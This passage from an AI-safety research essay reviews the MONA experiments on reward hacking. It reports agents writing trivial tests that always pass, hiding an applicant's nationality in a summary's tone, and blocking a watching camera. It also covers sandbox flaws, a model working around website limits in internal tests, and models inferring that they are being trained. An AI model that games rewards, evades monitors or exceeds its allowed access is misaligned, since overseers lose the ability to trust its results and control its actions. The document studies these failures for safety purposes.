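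The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same scores for each step and differed only in whether rewards from later steps also counted toward earlier actions.

| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote trivial tests and poor code that passed them | Earned less measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by hidden tests |
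| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Hid the nationality in the summary and used it | Did not use nationality, and scored about as high as possible without it |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the first environment, a language model checked whether the agent's tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. One agent repeatedly wrote the same test, which checked that an empty list produced an empty list, and then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. A research agent that designs its own evaluation could do something similar.

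In the loan environment, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent may have avoided openly mentioning nationality because of its earlier safety training, rather than to evade the monitor that penalized such mentions. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the mentions, and the results were almost the same.

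The camera environment is a small grid in which each box pushed into the hole earns 1 point and any other step loses 0.01. The camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in, so blocking it allows a second point. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analyzed the MONA team's released data from neural-network agents. The ordinary agent gamed the reward in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent gamed it in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

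These results show that MONA can prevent multi-step gaming in small environments designed to provoke it. The agents in the two language-model environments took only two steps per attempt. MONA does not prevent gaming that takes a single step. For example, an agent in the programming environment could write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

### What MONA costs

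A MONA agent will generally receive less measured reward than an ordinary one, since it doesn't optimize the total. In the programming environment, this improved the true results. The more serious drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. In research, the equivalent would be an idea whose value no reviewer can see in advance. None of the three environments had a good strategy that was surprising, so the experiments don't show how much an agent would lose by missing such strategies. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring for those.

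MONA's benefit also depends on how the overseer forms its approval. In the camera environment, agents could still do well with noisy approval if they optimized over somewhat more steps. But in the loan environment, agents gamed the reward again when approval depended on an outcome. A frozen model made a decision based on the agent's summary, and the success of that decision became the approval score. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen model's decision.

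Heath tested a learned model as the source of approval in the camera environment. Two simple classifiers, trained on sampled behavior, estimated the chance that an action was part of intended behavior and the chance that it was part of gaming, and the approval score was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent never gamed the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to game it, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

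### Is a citation predictor like an overseer?

Like MONA's overseer, a predictor trained on citations scores work before its consequences occur. If the predictor was trained only on other people's papers, nothing the agent causes later can affect the score. With either the overseer or the predictor, the agent can still get a higher score by making its work look better than it is.

An overseer approves of an action because they can see how it will help achieve something they want, whereas a citation predictor estimates what other researchers will do, whether or not anyone should want that. Farquhar and colleagues warn of a similar problem when an overseer delegates the forecast to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market. In the loan environment, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent was cheating. Similarly,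 even a perfectly accurate citation predictor could reward exaggerated claims if they attract citations.

The other difference is how training assigns credit. MONA scores each step separately and doesn't pass later scores back to earlier steps. GRPO usually gives one reward to the whole rollout. If a research agent picks a weak baseline and then reports a large improvement over it, a high forecast of the paper's impact at the end reinforces both actions. To get MONA's protection, the trainer would have to score the choice of baseline when the agent makes it and keep the final forecast from affecting that score. Credit assignment matters much less for Scientific Thinker, the idea generator trained on citation-based judgments, because it writes a single title and abstract, so the whole rollout is effectively one step. The remaining risk is single-step gaming, which MONA doesn't address.

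The experiments on MONA offer limited support for using impact forecasts as rewards. They show that removing feedback from later outcomes can prevent some kinds of gaming when the overseer's approval reflects what the designers want. They did not test a predictor of popularity or examine whether agents trained on foresight develop goals that extend beyond the episode.

### Training with and without real machines

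Execution rewards require running experiments on real machines. Often the agent itself runs them, writing files, installing software and starting programs, and it may have internet access. A trainer can compute an impact reward from text alone, as was done for Scientific Thinker. An agent trained this way can't email anyone or alter a server during training, whatever its goals are.

A trainer who needs real runs can leave them to a separate executor, as Si and colleagues did. The executor still needs a secure sandbox, since an idea can contain harmful instructions. Sandboxes often have flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several misconfigurations that models made use of in internal evaluations, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic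 cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions.

Internet access can also help a model learn about its own situation. Carlsmith points out that a model can more easily work out that it is in training, a precondition for scheming, if it has live information about the company that built it and how that company trains its models. Training on text alone removes this live source, but the model keeps what it learned in pretraining. Such training also does not show how an agent rewarded for predicted influence will behave once a developer gives it tools to seek real influence.
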